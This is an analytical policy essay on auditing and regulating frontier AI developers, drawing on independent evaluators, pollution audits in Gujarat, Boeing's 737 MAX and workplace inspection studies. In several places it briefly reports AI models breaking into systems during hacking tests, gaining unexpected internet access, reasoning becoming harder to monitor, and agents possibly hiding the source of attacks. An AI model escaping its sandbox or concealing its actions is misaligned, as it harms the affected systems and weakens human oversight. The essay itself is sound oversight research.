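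Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR, and that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

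The criticism of METR's authority is right, but the evidence does not fully support the suspicion of evasion. METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic, and its involvement has exposed a failure that the company had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

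METR didn't discover the fourth break-in. Anthropic found it because somebody outside the company was going to look at the records.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor who depends on the company for work may prefer not to look very hard. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when an auditor no longer depends on the company.

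The Indian state of Gujarat required its most polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. For two years, researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some factories. They randomly placed 233 of 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

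Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting the factory choose. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, so an auditor who invented a reading might get caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so lack of skill was not the main problem.

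Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it had accurate figures.

The experiment changed assignment, pay and checking together, so it can't show which mattered most. It also had advantages that an AI audit may lack, because Gujarat had numerical limits and a second engineer could put another probe in the same chimney. Two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a developer's argument for low risk is convincing. The findings apply best to compliance questions with a factual answer, such as whether staff ran a promised test, what the result was, and whether they released the model anyway.

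### Boeing's 737 MAX

Gujarat's auditors at least worked for separate firms. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. These employees owe a duty to the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers.

Boeing certified the 737 MAX under this system. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the plane's stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It also made MCAS work at low speeds. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds if the software went wrong. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both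 planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about a change to MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The group had therefore removed mentions of MCAS from its training report. The FAA had the legal power to demand more training or refuse certification, but on this point it knew only what Boeing's staff told it. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by a House committee, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

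The crashes involved both kinds of failure. Boeing's pilots had not been honest with the regulator, and the design, which relied on one sensor and a quick human reaction, was inadequate even where Boeing had described it accurately. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf and by penalizing companies that interfered with those employees.

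Congress did not abolish delegation, and the FAA could hardly manage without it. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American air travel had also become very safe while the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff. Delegation seems most dangerous for new and poorly understood features, where the regulator has no experience of its own to check the company's account against. Most of the important questions about a frontier model concern features like these.

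### Who would check under each proposal

The proposals for AI differ mainly in how far they separate the checker from the developer.

| Arrangement | Who examines the developer | Who chooses or pays the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The government chooses |
| MONITOR Act and FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Under July's FRONTIER text, the largest developers hired them |
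| Anthropic's leaked draft | Independent verifiers | The developer pays |
| ARI, phase one | The government | The government chooses |
| ARI, phase two | The government and one accredited verifier for each type of risk | The developer chooses the verifier; fees go through a public fund |
| ARI, phase three | Two accredited verifiers for each type of risk, with the government still doing a share | The developer chooses one and the government the other; fees go through the fund |
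| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor, every year | The developer hires the auditor |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | The developer hires the auditor |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to bank supervision. As Hashim and colleagues explain, government staff would test models before the company used them internally and again before release. They would measure the models against the government's own standards, so they would also assess adequacy. A developer could not replace an evaluator who gave it bad news. But officials who spend years in a company's offices can come to see its problems as the company does, or start hoping for a job there. ARI would therefore rotate both government and private examiners, and restrict them from taking jobs with the developers they examine.

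Under Anthropic's draft, companies would pay the verifiers who examine them, which is one of the features that the Gujarat experiment removed. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. ARI's blueprint would avoid this problem while still charging developers, who would pay into a fund run by the regulator. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

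Under ARI's proposal, private verifiers may eventually check whether a developer complies with its plan, but the government would never delegate judging whether the plan is adequate. ARI wants the government to do both jobs at first because no healthy market of verifiers exists. Private firms would take on checking for a type of risk only once the regulator had certified that enough of them were competent. For example, a private verifier might do much of the checking of hacking tests while government staff still did all the work on loss of control.

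Having two examiners also makes it easier to spot a bad one. If the verifier chosen by the developer finds no problems and the government's examiner finds six, ARI would have the regulator investigate the difference and reconsider the verifier's accreditation if the verifier had acted in bad faith. Verifiers would also face more liability as the public came to depend on them. The law might protect them from some lawsuits while the government was examining the same risks, but that protection would shrink as they took over the work.

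ARI would both test the model and inspect the company, since each can reveal what the other misses. A test may show that a model has crossed a threshold in the developer's plan although the developer took no action, while an inspection may show that the developer never ran a test. Incident reports and whistleblowers could lead to extra examinations.

The White House accord is much weaker. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies' controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible aim after the summer's break-ins, but the companies will set the minimum standards for those controls themselves,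 and they have until January 31 to put them in place. An auditor hired by the December deadline may therefore have no agreed standards to audit against for a month. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission has more power to check developers than any American regulator. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the documents are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that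 refuses access can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety rules.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, corrective order or fine under these powers, though it may have asked for documents privately. Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the developers.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) doubts that access will be enough, because developers still decide what counts as a good test. In the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI had to decide how to score refusals of dangerous tasks, since the model might have been unable to do them or merely unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the cautious choice for a test of dangerous abilities. A developer that counted them as failures could report a lower score for an equally capable model, and an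 official comparing the two reports might draw the wrong conclusion.

Martino Lena wants the office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgments, and to require every developer to explain its choice at each one. This would cost little and make safety reports easier to compare, but an official would still have to judge whether each choice was acceptable. For example, the same report said that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and OpenAI deployed the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. That decision could still be unsafe even if OpenAI explained it clearly.

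Evaluators can also easily lose access that they have no legal right to. Britain's AI Security Institute had no such right, and Anthropic did not let it test the Mythos 5.1 model before release, days before Amodei promised to bring in outside evaluators. The White House's wish to review new models first may have contributed to the decision.

### Independence and the shortage of examiners

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for a developer, used to work for one, or have friends who do. Regulators might lose much of this expertise if they applied the conflict-of-interest rules that accountants follow. But if they ignored conflicts, they could end up with auditors like those in Gujarat, who often underreported pollution when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

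Few people are needed by the standards of other industries. Six METR staff have been working inside Anthropic, and a team of that size at each of the six companies in the White House accord would come to 36 people, compared with the 10,000 the FAA spoke of. Gyges argues that six is too few, which may well be right, but a government could afford even ten times as many. Salaries are a bigger obstacle, which is why ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. ARI expects that the government could keep enough expertise but could not examine every developer continuously, so ARI would bring in private verifiers to handle the volume of work.

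One outside group can examine several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from agents that developers use internally. An examiner who has seen four companies can recognize that one of them is unusually careless, which the company's own staff may not know. Reviews can also improve a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, expected the company to revise the public version, and published an updated review that anticipated the changes.

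Much of the work of checking compliance doesn't require scarce experts. An ordinary auditor can read the logs and see whether a developer asked all fifty questions it promised to ask. Regulators can save their best people for judging whether the plans are adequate, as long as whoever checks compliance is competent and independent.

Random rechecks, as in Gujarat, would let a small government team oversee more tests than it could run itself. Suppose a private verifier reports on 200 tests a year and falsifies 20 of them. If officials repeat 20 tests chosen at random, they have about an 89% chance of catching at least one false report. A verifier that would lose its accreditation for a single false report has good reason not to falsify any. But officials must be able to run the tests themselves, so the government can't leave all the testing to private firms and keep only a legal department.

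Officials should also keep some inspections for places where they suspect trouble. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a separate experiment with 960 factories in Gujarat, in which Duflo and her colleagues roughly doubled the number of inspections at some factories and found no significant fall in pollution. The regulator was already inspecting the factories it suspected most. The researchers spread the extra visits more evenly, and inspectors found few serious offenders on them.

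When expertise and independence conflict, regulators can more safely relax independence for the people who run the technical tests than for those who assign, pay and recheck the testers. An expert with friends at a developer can still do honest work if the developer didn't choose her, can't cut her fee and can't stop her report, and if others may repeat her tests. An independent examiner who knows too little would be easier to mislead, as the FAA was about MCAS.

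## How regulators can tell which approach makes people safer

A competent, independent examiner can find out whether a developer kept to its plan or stayed within a limit. Finding out whether the plan or limit prevented any harm requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Researchers have seldom made such estimates, even for older industries. According to slides by Coglianese, a National Academies committee's early impression was that there was a "paucity of systematic empirical evidence" about different regulatory designs. The best studies concern pollution and workplace injuries, which happen often enough for researchers to count.

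### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest method is to measure harm before and after a rule starts, but harm can fall for reasons other than the rule. American chemical plants' toxic emissions, weighted by each chemical's toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. The industry's trade association launched a voluntary program called Responsible Care in 1989, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that companies outside the program improved at least as fast. Emissions also fell during a voluntary federal program called 33/50, but Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that participation was not associated with the fall.

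Chance can also make a useless rule look effective. In his testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine (2012) explained that injuries at a workplace usually decline soon after a big spike. If the spike prompts an inspection, the inspection seems to have caused the decline. Similarly, if a legislature regulates AI after a summer of unusually severe AI harms, the next summer may well be less harmful, whatever the law requires.

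A before-and-after study can show that something changed, but it is convincing evidence of the cause only if the change is large and sudden and little else happened at the time. Frontier AI rarely meets these conditions, because developers release new models every few months and the models tested under a new rule are different from those tested under the old one.

### Planning laws in 14 states

Researchers can estimate a rule's effect more reliably by comparing places that adopt it at different times. Suppose plants in a state with a new law cut their toxic releases from 100 tons to 70, while similar plants elsewhere cut theirs from 100 to 85. Looking only at the first state before and after the law would suggest a 30-ton effect. Subtracting the 15-ton drop elsewhere, which shows roughly what would have happened without the law, reduces the estimate to 15 tons. If a similar gap opens each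 time another state adopts the law, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. The method depends on both groups following the same trend in the absence of the law, which may not hold if states pass such laws when voters are already putting pressure on polluters.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this kind of variation to study a plan-based rule. In the 1990s, 14 American states required plants to review their production processes and write their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. Bennear followed just over 31,000 plants across the country and found that those under the planning laws cut their toxic releases more than the others did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

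The plants reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they handled in large quantities. A plant that cut its use of a solvent from 10,100 pounds a year to 9,900 could stop reporting it and appear to release none. Bennear therefore also examined whether plants under the planning laws reported fewer chemicals. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another paper on these state programs, also uses the states' different adoption dates and finds strong evidence that such programs can affect pollution.

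Of the studies described here, Bennear's comes closest to testing California's SB 53, which is also a plan-based rule. It is good evidence that a planning duty can change what companies do. Coglianese and Crum cite it in support of plan-based rules for AI, though they add that good results are "never guaranteed". The result may not carry over to AI, partly because a plant that wastes less of a chemical saves money by buying less of it, while a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its new model may only lose money by acting on the discovery.

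Researchers will also struggle to repeat Bennear's method for frontier AI. The planning duties of California, New York and Illinois start in 2026, 2027 and 2028, which would suit the method if the laws covered different developers, but the same few developers fall under all three. A developer that improves its testing for California will improve it for Illinois as well, so researchers can't use Illinois to see what would have happened without California's law.

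### Responsible Care

The chemical industry created Responsible Care after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They chose their own targets and sent the industry association a yearly self-assessment signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the self-assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

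King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each facility's size and type of product. Companies in the program were dirtier than similar companies when it began, and then improved more slowly. In a stricter analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying the program made members worse, but more confident that it did not improve them.

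Companies chose whether to join the program, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* could bias the result in either direction. The program would look useless if companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help, or effective if companies that were about to clean up anyway joined for the publicity.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for something that would push a company to join the program without directly affecting the plant being studied. For example, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but it shouldn't by itself change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they applied this method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%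 compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equaled roughly four years of that decline.

The same economists reached a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, found a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The pollution and accident findings could both be right if companies cared more about accidents, which can wreck their own plants, than about slow pollution, which mostly harms the neighbors.

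By 2002, critics were citing King and Lenox's work against the program. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. Outside certification became compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Because accidents are rare, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result should lower expectations of what an audit requirement can achieve by itself.

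Responsible Care is closer to the White House's voluntary Joint Commitment than to SB 53, because breaking its codes carried no legal penalty. The accident findings suggest that voluntary commitments may do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, than to prevent harm to people outside the company.

Certification schemes can also mislead evaluators if they admit only applicants with good safety records. Levine describes a federal program that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the program's methods, and the methods do nothing. Some firms will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join. The members will then appear safer than their industry and safer than they used to be. A private certifier that accepted only AI developers with clean records would create the same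 false impression.

### Randomly chosen inspections

If a lottery alone decides which workplaces inspectors visit, the visited and unvisited groups should be alike on average, so a later difference in injuries is probably due to the inspections. The Gujarat experiment used a lottery to assign factories to its new audit rules.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not picked. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement appeared to last at least five years, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

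The study was not fully randomized. According to the US Department of Labor's review, the researchers had no list of the firms that were in the lottery but not selected, so they had to find comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to carry out the inspections the lottery selected. The department therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate".

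A later study used a federal lottery with proper records and covered 13,251 establishments between 2001 and 2010, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of those not chosen within three years, and both would make inspections look less effective than they were. Using data from the same federal program, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% fall, and that better targeting could have prevented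 up to twice as many.

These studies test the enforcement of a whole rulebook. Much of it sets operating limits through fixed requirements, such as guards on machines. But California also requires employers to have a written injury prevention program, so its inspectors were enforcing a plan-based rule at the same time. The results support inspecting companies under either kind of rule, but they can't show which kind prevented more injuries. As Levine notes, the studies also leave out any effect on firms that become more careful because an inspector might come.

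The California figures apply poorly to AI because the firms had 34 employees on average and suffered ordinary injuries every year. The method is more useful, although a regulator would learn little from randomly selecting among six developers. It could instead randomly select combinations of developer and risk. ARI's blueprint covers five types of risk, which makes 30 combinations. Examiners could inspect 15 of these in the first year and all 30 in the second. If they then found fewer serious faults in the 15 they had already inspected than in the other 15, the first round had probably helped.

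With 15 combinations in each group, this experiment would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in the share with serious faults from 60% to 15%. A company criticized for its hacking tests might also improve its biology tests, which would be good for safety but would make the inspections look less effective.

### Near-miss records

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood instructions from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report close calls. NASA runs the system and removes the reporters' names. Aviation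 regulators generally don't penalize people for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

Regulators can use near-miss records to learn how a failure begins and identify a possible remedy before anybody dies. Coglianese and Crum recommend aviation-style reporting for AI, through a compulsory central system that would let companies and regulators investigate leads. These records can't show how often failures happen, because they contain only what people noticed and chose to report. For the same reason, a fall in reports after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule worked.

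### Counting catastrophes

Regulators cannot use any of these methods to determine directly whether a rule prevents catastrophes. As with an agent that passes every trial, five years without a catastrophe rule out only high rates, in this case averages above about 0.6 a year at 95% confidence. If catastrophes happened once every five years on average, there would be a 37% chance of going five years without one.

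Comparing two kinds of rule takes far longer. Suppose developers under one rule each cause an average of r₁ catastrophes a year, and those under another cause r₂. The number of developer-years that researchers must observe in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If one rule halves the rate from 0.1 to 0.05, n is about 470. The table shows how the answer changes when events are more common, assuming three developers follow each rule.

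| Events per developer-year under the two rules | Developer-years needed in each group | Calendar years, with three developers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.005 | About 4,700 | About 1,570 |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | About 470 | About 157 |
| 1 and 0.5 | About 47 | About 16 |
| 10 and 5 | About 4.7 | About 1.6 |

By the end of the 157-year study, one group would have had about 47 catastrophes and the other 23 or 24. The formula also assumes that events are independent, so the researchers would need still more time if one flaw shared by several developers caused a cluster of disasters.

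Drug regulators have an easier task than AI regulators. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and that trials include enough patients for ordinary statistics to work. Drug regulators can also identify the product and see that a company has tested it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that these conditions hold for frontier AI. The National Academies noted a similar difficulty in older high-hazard industries, where a regulation's effect on catastrophic risk can be hard to observe.

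### What regulators can measure sooner

As the table shows, an event that is 100 times as common needs only a hundredth as much observation. Regulators can therefore learn faster by measuring the failures that might lead to a catastrophe, provided they choose the right ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP was reassured by its falling rate of personal injuries. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for a sign that its processes were safe. The injury rate included accidents such as slips and falls, which are a poor indicator of whether a tower of fuel is about to overflow.

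Breaches found by surprise inspection are a better measure because inspectors can test the safeguards directly. Suppose officials choose 50 of a developer's test environments at random and try to reach the internet from each. If eight allow the connection, the breach rate is 16%, with an uncertainty range of about 7% to 29%. To tell reliably whether a new rule had cut the rate to 6%, officials would need about 150 checks before the rule and 150 after. The checks must be random as well as unannounced, because inspectors who visit only the places they suspect will find more breaches but won't learn how common breaches are.

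Regulators could also measure how long a developer takes to detect a failure, and how long it then takes to stop it. The average can mislead because it leaves out failures that nobody has found, so a developer that searches more thoroughly can look worse. In August, for example, a more thorough search by Anthropic uncovered a break-in from January, which added a delay of about seven months to the company's record. A fairer test is a drill in which officials plant a harmless simulated breach and time the response. They know when the breach began, and can count it as a failure if the staff never notice.

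To judge whether a developer can see what its own systems are doing, regulators can track the share of incidents that outsiders report first. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own test. A falling share is encouraging, but less so if small companies have stopped checking their logs or agents have become better at hiding where an attack came from.

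Repeat failures show whether developers learn from an incident. Regulators would have to decide in advance what counts as a repeat, because a company allowed to choose the definition afterwards would prefer a narrow one. For example, network mistakes were behind both the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July and an OpenAI model's internet access in September. The industry repeated its mistake within months if "network misconfiguration" counts as one cause, but it may have repeated nothing if each faulty setting counts as a separate cause.

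Regulators can use all four measures to compare rules as well as companies. If a fixed limit on network access reduces the breach rate and a duty to plan for network security doesn't, lawmakers have a reason to prefer the limit for that hazard. They couldn't conclude from that result which approach is better for biological weapons.

### When more reports are good news

Suppose developers have 40 serious incidents in one year and report 25% of them. After a new law, they have 20 incidents and report 90%. The regulator receives 10 reports in the first year and 18 in the second, so the industry appears much more dangerous even though it has halved its incidents.

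Enforcement can change how many workplace injuries companies report. In the late 1980s, federal officials fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records. According to Levine, the injury rates reported by very large plants then more than doubled. To avoid this problem, the California inspection study used workers' compensation claims, because an inspection doesn't change anyone's incentive to file one. Self-reported pollution data have the same weakness. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify what plants report.

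Regulators can use a second, independent source to estimate how many incidents they are missing. Suppose developers report 20 break-ins and victims separately report 15, with 10 break-ins on both lists. The developers reported 10 of the victims' 15, or two-thirds. If they report two-thirds of all break-ins, their 20 reports imply a total of 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five went unreported. Conspicuous break-ins are probably more likely to appear on both lists, which would make this estimate too low.

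AI regulators don't yet have a data source as good as workers' compensation claims, but cloud providers' logs and insurance claims could serve the same purpose. The law can also make honest reporting less risky for developers. ARI's blueprint would bar the government from penalizing a developer merely for a truthful disclosure, and would protect developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith. If a regulator treats each additional report as a sign of failure, companies will learn to look less hard for incidents.

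### Reviews and expiry dates

Several laws and proposals require somebody to check later whether they are working.

| Review | When | Main evidence it would collect |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Technology's recommendations | Yearly, from January 1, 2027 | Technical developments, scientific literature and standards that bear on whom the law should cover |
| California emergency office's summary | Yearly, from January 1, 2027 | Anonymized totals of critical safety incidents |
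| California Attorney General's summary | Yearly, from January 1, 2027 | Anonymized totals of whistleblowers' reports |
| European Commission's review of the AI Act's lists | Yearly | Whether to change the banned practices and high-risk uses |
| European Commission's wider evaluations | From August 2028, with a full report by August 2029 and every four years after that | Regulators' resources, penalties, technical standards and the system of supervision |
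| ARI's efficacy reviews | In the later years of a nine-year law | The performance of its standards, examinations and disclosure rules |

California's Department of Technology must advise legislators each year on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them. Its advice could lead legislators to update an outdated computing threshold, but it would not show whether the covered developers had become safer. The incident summary is more relevant, although its totals will exclude events that fall outside the narrow reporting duty. The state could also publish the results of random inspections, which the law does not require, to produce the evidence that Singer and colleagues hope for from SB 53.

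Europe's evaluations are broader. The Commission must also assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and must consider AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes changes to the Act. But the items the Act specifically requires it to report, such as national authorities' budgets and the fines they impose, mostly measure regulatory activity. Many fines could mean that enforcement is strong or that companies are ignoring the rules. The Commission could tell the difference if the AI Office used its inspection powers on a random sample of models as well as on those it suspected of breaking the rules.

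ARI would go further by having the scheme expire after nine years. Before Congress had to decide on renewal, reviewers and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would each assess every part of the scheme, including any transfer of work from government examiners to private verifiers. They could use results from examiners' tests of models throughout the period and developers' quarterly figures on automated research.

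An expiry date forces Congress to look at the evidence, but a law that works can also lapse because Congress is deadlocked. ARI does not specify how its reviewers would judge efficacy. Nine years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one every three years, so a good safety record alone would show very little about whether the law works. Reviewers would need breach rates and detection times from the first year, and preferably from before the rules took effect, because surprise inspections cannot be done retroactively.
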